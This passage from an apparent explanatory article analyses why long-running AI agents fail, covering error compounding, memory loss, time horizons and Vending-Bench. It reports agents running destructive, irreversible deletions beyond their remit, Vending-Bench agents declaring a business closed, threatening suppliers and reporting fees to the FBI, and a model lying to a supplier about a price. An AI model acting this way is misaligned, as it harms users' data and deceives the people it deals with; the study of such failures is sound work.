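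The developer would presumably have approved of the command if the address had led to a disposable database, so the agent overstepped its authority less than in the PocketOS deletion. It could do this much damage partly because the developer had given it access to production instead of sandboxing it with only a test database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The only source is the developer's own report, but the mechanism is easier to accept than Gupta's because it follows from how Prisma normally works.

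### Commands whose target depends on the state

In the PocketOS and Prisma cases, the agent identified the target of a destructive command by an ID or address whose meaning depended on facts outside the command. Variables in shell commands create the same danger. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while working in Codex. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex, the model had most often tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

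Sottiaux doesn't say exactly how the two got confused. The model may have set the variable in one shell and run the deletion in another, where `$HOME` still had its old value. In that case, printing the variable in the same shell just before the deletion would have revealed the problem. The problem mostly occurred when users had given Codex full access with no sandbox and no automatic review, so these cases are mixed as well. The users would hardly have objected to the agent deleting its own temporary folder, but it had far more access than that job required. Sottiaux's explanation is the only one of these that comes from a vendor's investigation of several reports.

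*Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, published by The CyberSec Guru, reproduces a command that shows a similar error. The article is a secondary account based on a user's bug report, and its discussion of account privileges is unreliable, but readers can check the shell syntax. On 19 July 2026 Claude Code was clearing an application's cache for the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, which documents historic inscriptions. For each cache folder, its command was supposed to start a second shell and delete the contents of the folder named in the variable `$1`. Because the agent had put the instruction in double quotes, the first shell filled in `$1` too early, when it was empty. The second shell therefore received an instruction to delete everything from the top of the file system down.

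The agent's command also discarded all error messages. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes another incident, in which a deletion that started at the top of the file system produced thousands of "Permission denied" messages as it reached system files. Messages like these would have been a strong sign that the Mythic Society's command had gone far beyond a cache folder.

According to The CyberSec Guru, the agent noticed that files were vanishing and twice tried to stop the process, but a safety classifier in Claude Code blocked both attempts. The user stopped the deletion after about four minutes by shutting down the Linux environment, but by then it had spread to the computer's Windows drives, which were accessible from Linux. The society lost about 15% of its archive, and recovery software found the file names but no data. If the account is right, the agent corrected its belief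 while some files could still be saved, but the harness prevented it from acting.

Some incidents are too thinly documented to classify. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the claim comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online. The number and speed of the deletions indicate how much access the agent had, but not whether it mistook one folder for another or meant to delete those files.

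## How errors compound in a computation of 196 tool calls

In several of these incidents, a single command did the damage. An agent that works for hours takes hundreds of steps, so it has hundreds of chances to make such an error. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and needs every one of *n* steps to be right, its chance of success is

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that is right 99% of the time therefore gets through 196 dependent steps only about 14% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find *H*ₛ, the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to *s*:

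*H*ₛ = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Success over 196 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 14 |
| 99% | 14% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 98% | about 6,900 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow when it is not. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference on a single step, but with it a task of 200 steps goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

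The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that the chance of an error stays the same throughout the run, and that the agent never repairs an error. The last assumption is false for the terminal runs, where agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Researchers have tested the other two with artificial tasks in which a program can check every step.

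### Carrying four numbers through MD5

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute an MD5 hash by hand. MD5 turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint called a digest. For a short text, it starts from four fixed numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and mixes the text into them over 64 rounds. Each number has 32 bits, so it can be up to ten decimal digits long.

Pai and Xian gave the model a tool for each basic operation. The model makes three calls in each round. It fetches the round's constants, has a tool combine *b*, *c* and *d*, and has another tool mix the result with *a* and a piece of the text to get one new number. Two calls at the start and two at the end bring the total to 196.

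The tools store nothing between calls, so the model has to copy the current numbers into every request. It also has to rotate them at the end of each round. The old *d* becomes *a*, the new number becomes *b*, the old *b* becomes *c*, and the old *c* becomes *d*. Getting this rotation wrong was the most common new error. The next tool accepts any four numbers, so it returns a normal-looking result and no error message. The digest is then wrong, because in MD5 even a small change alters the whole output.

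Errors in this task are hard to repair because the agent can find them only by rereading its own earlier steps. The website-building agent could have printed its current directory at any time, but no file or service holds the correct values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which exist only in the transcript.

The decisive error is also much easier to identify than in a coding task. Pai and Xian compared every call with a correct computation and found the first one that differed. They then inserted only that error into the correct algorithm, checked the resulting digest, and concluded that each failed run had a single original error that spread through the rest of the computation.

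The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On one hosting provider, Fireworks, it completed 34 runs and got the digest right in 21 of them, or 62%. Another 71 Fireworks sessions produced no digest, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. The true rate is probably between the two, because the 20% counts some development runs that Pai and Xian aborted, while the 62% leaves out sessions in which the model looped or stopped early. In the *p*ⁿ model, a 62% success rate corresponds to about one fatal error per 400 calls, and 20% to about one per 120. On a second provider, Groq, gpt-oss-120b completed only two runs, both wrong, and another 71 sessions produced no digest.

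The failures don't look like independent errors at a constant rate. If the rate were constant and 20% of the 105 Fireworks sessions succeeded, about 19 should have failed within the first 24 calls, but more than 30 stopped that early. The aborted development runs may explain part of this excess, but they can't explain why the model jumped straight from round 39 to round 48 in seven long runs, none of them successful. The eight skipped rounds are the second half of a 16-round block, and a couple of runs also skipped the second half of the block before it. Skipping eight rounds removes 24 calls, which would account for a failure Pai and Xian mention that ended after 172 calls instead of 196. A model that makes the same mistake at the same place in different runs has an error rate much higher than 0.3% at a few steps and lower than that elsewhere.

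In a harder version, Pai and Xian had a second copy of the model do the arithmetic instead of the tools. They ran each calculation three times and took the majority answer, which removed most of the copy's typical errors, where it subtracted the wrong multiple of 2³² when a sum grew too large. Keeping track of the state was harder for the model than the arithmetic, and runs in which the first model had lost track of the numbers still failed even when the researchers corrected every arithmetic error.

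The harness also made a large difference. Before each call, gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate output channel. The model could carry the four numbers to the end if the harness sent this reasoning back on later turns, but success collapsed if the harness removed it. Moving the same words into the visible reply did not help, and the model usually began to loop or finished prematurely within 12 to 24 calls. Pai and Xian conclude that the reasoning channel serves as the model's working memory. The model may instead have failed because the altered layout differed from the format used in its training. Either way, some hosting services reject the reasoning field, so a developer can get a much worse agent from the same model by changing provider.

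### Errors that make further errors more likely

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and answered with the new total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first addition right. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

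To separate new errors from inherited ones, the researchers also scored each turn on its own. They counted an answer as correct if it differed from the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the run went on, so the models were getting worse at the same simple step.

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The growing transcript might be harder to process, whatever it contains, or the mistakes in it might cause new ones. To separate these, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. With a faultless history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

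Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

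In the MD5 computation, one slip makes every later value wrong even if the model performs every later step correctly. In self-conditioning, earlier errors make the model perform later steps worse. A terminal agent could have both problems. If it doesn't notice that it is wrong about its current folder, correct commands write files to the wrong place, and a transcript full of failed attempts may make its next attempt worse.

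Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning matters outside the addition task. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. These estimates are loose, since the researchers looked for repeated mistakes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because its belief about the world has not changed.

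Of the several methods tested to reduce the effect, the most successful was thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, so old errors no longer caused new ones. This result doesn't show that the models repaired the total, because a correct addition to a wrong total still counts as accurate.

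Thinking also let models do much longer computations in a single reply. GPT-5 could sum 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could sum 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, this would mean about one error per 10,000 additions. Leading agents now generally use thinking models, so self-conditioning of this kind is probably a smaller problem for them than for the models in the main experiment.

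The harness for the Qwen3 thinking models dropped their earlier reasoning, and Sinha and colleagues think this may have protected the models from their old mistakes. In the MD5 experiment, dropping the earlier reasoning ruined the run. The difference may lie in training, because the Qwen3 models learned to reason afresh without earlier reasoning in the prompt. The tasks also differ, because the last answer in the addition task contains the one value that matters, while an MD5 agent without its reasoning has to reconstruct the four numbers and its position in the procedure from a long list of calls.

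The 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model also stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the prompt, and a smaller window worked better than a larger one. This is safe in the addition task because the last total is all the model needs from its history. But a coding agent may need a constraint that it read 50 steps ago, so removing older turns could replace self-conditioning with errors caused by missing context.

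Asking the models on each turn to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, gave mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the tokens used for checking filled the context window earlier, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself.

### A wrong counter beside correct sums

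An agent can also perform every local operation correctly while carrying a wrong value from step to step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scores these abilities separately, following up the work of Sinha and colleagues. In his task, a small model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write the number of records processed so far, copy a code, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

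Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines. The model never got the counter wrong in 16,000 steps. Its error rate for codes and sums stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step on the first machine. The error rate for duplicates rose on both machines, from about 0.2% in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Much of that rise came from the task getting harder, since only late records could repeat a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier. The model did not get worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps before, but it reported more and more new codes as duplicates. A rising error rate is therefore not always a sign of self-conditioning.

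Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The counter failed in all 20 runs on each machine, and on the second machine it was wrong on 5,072 of 8,000 lines. The error rate for codes and sums did not clearly change. A check of each record's sum would have found almost nothing wrong with these runs. A list of the codes seen so far reduced errors about duplicates but also made the counter fail in every run. Context that helps with one part of a task can evidently damage the state that the model carries for another.

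Once the counter was wrong, it tended to stay wrong. In a separate experiment, Serval altered one of the model's answers at about step 100 so that its counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false value. When he added a line with the correct value before each later record, the counter was correct again within two steps.

Such reminders also countered the effect of the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, in none with them, and in 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs in which Serval could test it, the counter never recovered in five, and in four others it recovered for a while and then went wrong again.

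The correct value came from Serval's own program, which counted the records it sent. Real agents often lack such a source, although a harness could reliably supply some facts, such as the current directory or the number of files processed. The evidence is also limited to one small model and a counter that only increases by one. It still suggests that stating a correction once may not be enough, because the false value remains in the transcript and can continue to influence the model.

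### Adding repair to the model

The *p*ⁿ model treats every error as fatal. A slightly richer model lets the agent repair some of them. Suppose an agent on the right track makes an error with probability *e* at each step. While the error remains, the agent repairs it with probability *r* per step, or becomes locked into failure with probability *l* per step. Otherwise the error stays open for another step. The share of errors that end in lock-in is then *l*/(*r* + *l*), so the rate of fatal errors is approximately

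*e* × *l* / (*r* + *l*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that *e* is 0.02, *r* is 0.3 and *l* is 0.1. Without repair, the agent would have a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of completing 100 steps. With repair, only a quarter of its errors are fatal, which lowers the fatal rate from 2% to 0.5% per step and raises the chance of success to about 61%. The formula is slightly optimistic, as tracking the agent's condition step by step gives a 59% chance that it ends on the right track and a 3% chance that it ends with an error still open.

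| Illustrative case | Fatal errors per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2% | 13% |
| Repair as above | 0.5% | 61% |
| Half as many errors | 0.25% | 78% |
| Repair twice as likely | 0.29% | 75% |
| Lock-in half as likely | 0.29% | 75% |
| Half of all errors silent and never repaired | 1.25% | 28% |

An agent can therefore improve in three different ways. Better knowledge of its tools would lower *e*, a quick check after each command would raise *r*, and a backup would lower *l* by keeping mistakes reversible for longer. With these figures, all three have similar effects.

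But an agent has almost no chance of repairing a silent error until something reveals it. In the last row, half of the errors are silent, which would limit the agent's success to about 37% even if it repaired every visible error. Raising that limit requires either checks that reveal silent errors or fewer silent errors.

The richer model still assumes constant rates, but self-conditioning would make *e* rise after the first few errors. The chance of repair might also fall over time, for example if an agent has misdiagnosed the problem and keeps applying the wrong fix. We can't take *r* and *l* directly from the terminal runs, because the recovery rates observed there come from runs that annotators had already sorted into successes and failures.

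### Time horizons and constant hazard

Current agents appear to do far better than these calculations suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

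The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that data of this kind might reflect a constant hazard. Hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent has not failed yet. On this reading, each extra minute of human work in a task carries the same risk, which is the *p*ⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

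*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

The 80% horizon is therefore about 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1.4% of it. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of only about 23 minutes. A user who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would have to limit the model to tasks far shorter than 27 hours.

METR records whether an agent finished the task, so errors that the agent repaired don't appear in the result. Agents could therefore make errors often even if the hazard were constant. In the model with repair, the hazard corresponds to the rate of fatal errors, which can fall because agents make fewer errors or repair more of them. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes,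 along with better reasoning and tool use.

METR's figures don't fit a constant hazard very well. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quotes a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. A constant hazard would put their 80% horizons at about 44 and 30 minutes, but METR estimated 25 and 20 minutes, so the models were less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant hazard would predict from their 50% horizons.

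This comparison is weaker than it looks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that both horizons come from a logistic curve fitted to an agent's successes and failures, and the curve's shape influences the 80% figure. The page also contains more direct evidence. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the same hazard applied to all of these tasks, GPT-5 would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success on each. With six attempts per task, METR's current practice, it should then have succeeded every time on fewer than 7% of them.

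Tasks of the same length evidently vary widely in difficulty for an agent, since some contain an obstacle it can't get past and others contain nothing it finds hard. This mix would also explain why the 80% horizon is so short, because some short tasks contain such obstacles too. A user who knows that an agent always succeeds on a particular kind of task can trust it with longer tasks of that kind than the average suggests.

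Fithian (2026) found another departure from the constant hazard when he reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 METR tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Under a constant hazard, a model with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 98% of two-minute tasks but only 71% of half-hour ones. The time a task takes a human is apparently a poor measure of how many risky steps it contains, at least in that range.

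The figure of about 23 minutes at 99% is therefore an extrapolation from a model whose predictions are already off at 80%. If a language model with a 27-hour horizon had a logistic curve of the same shape as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours and its 99% horizon about 6 minutes, though this is also an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

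Even the 50% horizons of the strongest models are uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January would take a person eight hours or longer. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR added much longer tasks in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

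The times humans take on the tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

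Reliability on real work may be lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for actual work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's data. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the estimates from a general index of model capability, not from METR's tests of the same models, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, a substantial gap would not be surprising, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

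## Controlled tests of missing information

Long runs are harder than short ones, and they also give the harness more chances to remove information the model will need, whether by cutting the middle out of long tool outputs, dropping the oldest turns or compacting the transcript. A failed run may show that a needed fact had left the context, but the agent might have failed even with that fact. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, the source of the restoration experiment mentioned earlier, Mehrotra and colleagues tested directly whether missing information causes failure.

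### What the rest of a task requires

Most of a transcript is irrelevant to the agent's remaining work. Mehrotra and colleagues define the Execution Information Requirement (EIR) as the least information about the past that the agent must still be able to access to finish the task correctly.

Their example is an agent that has been exploring a code base to find a time zone bug. It must now name the file to edit and say whether the code should return an "aware" time, which includes a time zone, or a "naive" one, which doesn't. Six different histories could have led to this point. Two of them differ but both call for `dates.py` and "aware", so the agent can forget which one happened. A third calls for `dates.py` and "naive", so the agent must be able to distinguish it from the first two. The six histories lead to four different pairs of answers. Remembering which pair applies takes log₂ 4 =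 2 bits, however many thousands of tokens the agent read.

In general, two histories *x* and *x*′ belong to the same group if

*F*(*x*, *u*) = *F*(*x*′, *u*) for every *u*

Here *u* is any sequence of inputs that could still arrive, and *F* gives the correct outputs from then on. If the possible histories form *N* groups, then

EIR = log₂ *N* bits

A memory that can't distinguish *N* cases must sometimes store the same thing for two histories from different groups. The agent then responds identically to both, and for some future input that response is wrong for at least one of them. This memory includes any notes and files the agent can reread.

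The EIR is a requirement for guaranteed success. An agent with less memory may still succeed if it guesses well or never needs the missing information. Unlike a belief state in a POMDP, the EIR does not depend on how probable each history is.

### Removing a result and restoring it

Mehrotra and colleagues built LACUNA, a program that generates tasks whose information requirements are known in advance. In one task, the model receives a new number at each of 64 steps, adds two of its last 16 answers to it, and answers with the last four digits of the sum. It learns which two answers to use only at that step, so it can't safely discard any of the 16. Each answer has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so the EIR is about 213 bits. If the model only had to track the largest number so far, 13.3 bits would be enough for any number of steps.

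Before every step, the harness cleared the context and then showed the model the rule, the new input and a fixed number of its most recent answers. When it showed all 16, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no errors. GPT-4.1 Mini got only 4% of the sums right even with full information, so the researchers excluded it when attributing addition errors to missing numbers.

The main causal test used an easier task, in which the model alternately stores a number and recalls an earlier one. All four models could do this perfectly with full information. The harness then showed only the last four answers, but a recall could require an older one. On steps where the needed number was missing, accuracy was 11.3%. Restoring the number raised accuracy to 100%, while adding an irrelevant number of the same length instead lowered it to 0%.

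The 100% result is unsurprising, because the missing number is the answer in this task and the model only had to copy it. The 0% result is more informative because it shows that not just any added text would help. It is also lower than the result with nothing added, so the models probably copied the irrelevant number. The 11.3% is far above chance for a guess among 10,000 values, possibly because an earlier recall left a copy of the right number in view under a different label.

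Stronger evidence comes from a task in which the model still had to work out the answer. At each step, it had to find the largest of several values, including two earlier results. Accuracy over the whole run was 64% when nothing was added, 71% when irrelevant numbers were added, and 100% when the missing numbers were restored.

### How one gap spreads

In the addition task, a missing number also damages later steps. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a run in which the harness showed 12 answers instead of 16. The model was right until step 14, the first step to need a number that was no longer visible. Only six of the last 51 answers were correct. Of the 45 errors, 19 occurred at steps with a missing input and 26 at steps where the model reused its own wrong results. The model made no mistakes in adding the numbers it used. As in the MD5 computation, the later errors were inherited and not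 a sign of self-conditioning.

With eight answers visible, the models got 16% of the sums right. They would have got about 36% if each gap had affected only its own step.

In one run, the first gap came at step 7, which needed the answers from steps 1 and 5 when only the answer from step 5 was visible. The correct result was 6392. GPT-5.6 answered 3090 and did not mention that anything was missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the answers it could see and then also gave 3090, so the two models may have made the same substitution. Claude Opus 4.6 stated that the answer from step 1 was not available, but it carried on too. These replies show that a later step can receive a made-up value with no warning. The task offered no way to recover the number and no credit for declining to answer, so it didn't test what the models would have done if they could have looked it up or asked.

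### Enough storage, but the wrong contents

An agent with room for everything it needs may still keep the wrong things. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the three stronger models on the addition task with two rules for what to keep. One rule keeps the latest answers. The other, LRU, which is common in computer memory, discards whatever the agent has gone longest without using.

| Rule | Answers kept | Steps with a missing input | Accuracy |
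|---|---|---|---|
| Latest answers | 16 | 0 | 93.4% |
| LRU | 16 | 13.3 | 41.0% |
| LRU | 20 | 5.7 | 44.1% |
| LRU | 32 | 0 | 92.5% |

LRU does badly here because the task picks at random from the last 16 answers, so recent use doesn't predict future use. LRU keeps old answers that can no longer be picked and discards newer ones that can. Restoring the missing numbers raised LRU's accuracy with 16 answers from 41.0% to 93.4%, while adding irrelevant numbers raised it only to 44.4%. With 20 answers, fewer than six steps per run lacked an input, yet more than half of all answers were wrong, mostly because of the spread described above.

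Discarding the least recently used item (LRU) works reasonably well in some tasks. In a lookup task where some items were requested much more often than others, the requested item was in storage 44% of the time with LRU, compared with 11% for a fixed selection.

The storage format also affected accuracy. In the recall task, with LRU deciding what to keep, storing each number under a label (key-value storage) raised accuracy by 26 to 33 percentage points over free text for all four models. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76% with free text when it chose what to keep, compared with 66% for key-value storage under LRU. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse when it made that choice itself. Results also varied between ready-made memory systems. On the recall task, Graphiti scored 100% and Letta 37%, although neither had an enforced storage limit.

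An agent that has lost a result can sometimes reconstruct it from earlier ones. If those are missing too, the number of results it must recover can grow quickly. In the addition task, recovering a late result took 13 calculations on average when each step depended on one earlier step, and about 45 when each depended on up to four, provided that the agent reused what it had already recovered. Without reuse, the second case would have taken about 11 billion calculations, because the agent would have recalculated the same early steps many times.

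Mehrotra and colleagues gave models 88 such reconstructions. The model chose which results to read, and the harness did the arithmetic. The model recovered the target in 69 attempts, always with the fewest possible reads, and stopped too early in the other 19. Stopping early may be mainly a weakness of older models. In the 16 attempts that the researchers break down by model, only GPT-4.1 Mini stopped early, in two of its four attempts. They do not report which models were responsible for the other 17 early stops.

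### Information demand in real coding runs

Four-digit numbers are an extreme case because nothing else in the task hints at a missing one. A coding agent that has lost a file's name can often guess it, search for it or open the folder again. The experiments therefore show that missing information can cause errors, but not how often it does in practice.

To study real runs, Mehrotra and colleagues developed VESTIGE, which uses the log of a finished run to reconstruct which files the agent read, changed and later used. At each point in the run, it estimates how much of the available file content the agent would still use to reach the files that a known solution changes. The run's peak demand is the largest of these estimates, measured in tokens.

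In 3,592 runs of Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, runs with higher peak demand failed more often. After adjustment for run length and task difficulty, each doubling of demand raised the odds of failure by only 1.6%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.8% to an increase of 4.1%, so the data are compatible with no effect.

This is good evidence that demand alone doesn't explain these failures, but weaker evidence about missing information, because an agent that needs a lot of information and keeps all of it has a high peak demand and no gap. Peak demand averaged about 4,500 tokens across all the study's OpenHands runs, and the nominal context window was 128,000 tokens, so most agents probably had plenty of room. That average is somewhat too low because VESTIGE assigns zero demand to runs in which the agent never opened a relevant file. Adjusting for difficulty could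 also hide a real effect if some tasks are difficult because they require the agent to remember a lot.

A second comparison covers 3,592 runs with actual gaps, in which the harness had shortened a file view and cut out a line that the known solution changes. Agents that saw the line in a later view, before they first edited the file, solved 48.5% of their tasks, compared with 35.8% for agents that never saw it. The difference largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the two groups having worked on different tasks. However, the estimates were imprecise, and one was compatible with a one-third reduction in the odds of success. An agent may also have learned what the line contained in another way, such as from an error message.

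### Using the wrong version of a result

An agent can also go wrong when everything it needs is still available. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 data analysis tasks averaging 33 requests each. The agents worked in a notebook that kept their variables from one request to the next. In a task about the film market, for example, one request adds a penalty to a score, and a later one asks for the current top markets with their scores from before the penalty. The agent has to remember that both versions of the score exist, use the new one to pick the markets, and report the old one.

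The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 48% of the answers right. The five models' average accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Xu and colleagues had Codex label the errors and checked a sample by hand. The most common errors that they linked to the length of the task were answers that were wrong only because they built on an earlier wrong result. Choosing, updating or restoring the wrong version was also common. Failures to recall or use earlier information were less common.

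This suggests that a larger memory would not fix most of these failures. But some of the inherited errors may have begun as failures of recall. Later requests also tended to depend on more earlier results, which accounts for part of the fall in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also cleared the notebook's variables partway through some tasks while leaving the conversation intact. This slightly helped agents that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well. They infer that clearing the variables can remove accumulated errors but also useful results. The harm to the good runs is plausible, but the small benefit to the bad ones may be a statistical artefact. They grouped tasks by their score without a reset, and tasks that had scored low partly through bad luck would tend to score higher on any second attempt.

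### Vending-Bench and full context windows

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and told a sub-agent to fill the machine. The main agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but it could write notes and search them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs, although it sold nothing in its worst run. The one person who tried the task reached a final worth of $844.

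Runs usually went wrong in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. The goods often came later that day, so the sub-agent reported it had nothing to stock. Waiting or checking the inventory again would have solved the problem. Instead, in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before its goods arrived, and then spent much of the run threatening the supplier with legal action.

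A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, but then reread a delivery email and noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to restock. The model filled the machine and made some sales.

In these runs, the agent had the email but read an expected delivery date as a completed delivery, so lost information isn't needed to explain the original error. Unverified assumptions of this kind were the most common error in the terminal runs.

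Backlund and Petersson argue that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. Across nine models, the average day on which a model's 30,000-token window filled up had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average day on which it stopped selling. They also tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows.

The correlation is a weak basis for that conclusion because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, before its window filled on day 111. For the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even this doesn't show that full windows cause failure, since a model that writes a lot each day fills its window sooner and also uses up its limit of 2,000 messages in fewer days.

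The harness starts dropping old text once the window fills, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. This timing counts against the idea that the models failed simply because their input kept growing, but they may still have failed because they lost information. The test with GPT-4o mini is better evidence on whether lost information was the cause, because a larger window drops less text. However, it covers one weak model with five runs per setting.

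Current models do much better on the successor, which covers a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Andon Labs, which runs both benchmarks, reports on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. The new version also has better tools for notes and reminders, which may explain some of the improvement.

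*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with an average of $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. These totals aren't comparable with those from the first version, which counted unsold stock and ended after a set number of messages. They are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Poor bargaining and cautious ordering probably explain much of that gap. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628, and 新智元 lists weak memory among its problems, along with small orders and high purchase prices.

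Lost details remain common even among strong models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that models "misremember prices all the time". The company therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda and, 13 steps later, emailed a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, the discounted price it had asked for and been refused. Someone who read only the email could easily have mistaken the false price for a memory error.

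## Shakey's plan executor

To finish a task, an agent needs some information about the past, but certain facts must also be true in the present. A robot that has to push a box through a door needs the door to be open, however it got there. Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) found a way to identify the present facts that the rest of a plan depends on. Their program PLANEX checked these facts after every action by the mobile robot Shakey and used the results to choose the next action. *Model-Based Execution Monitoring* (Bjäreland, 2001) traces the use of execution monitoring in artificial intelligence back to Shakey.

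Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range finder, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A large computer controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects SRI's technical reports on the project, which ran from 1966 to 1972.

### How STRIPS describes an action

Shakey's software kept a world model, a set of logical statements such as INROOM(BOX1, R2), which means that box 1 is in room R2. This model was the robot's belief state, although most of its statements had no estimate of how likely they were to be true. The planner, STRIPS, searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true in the model.

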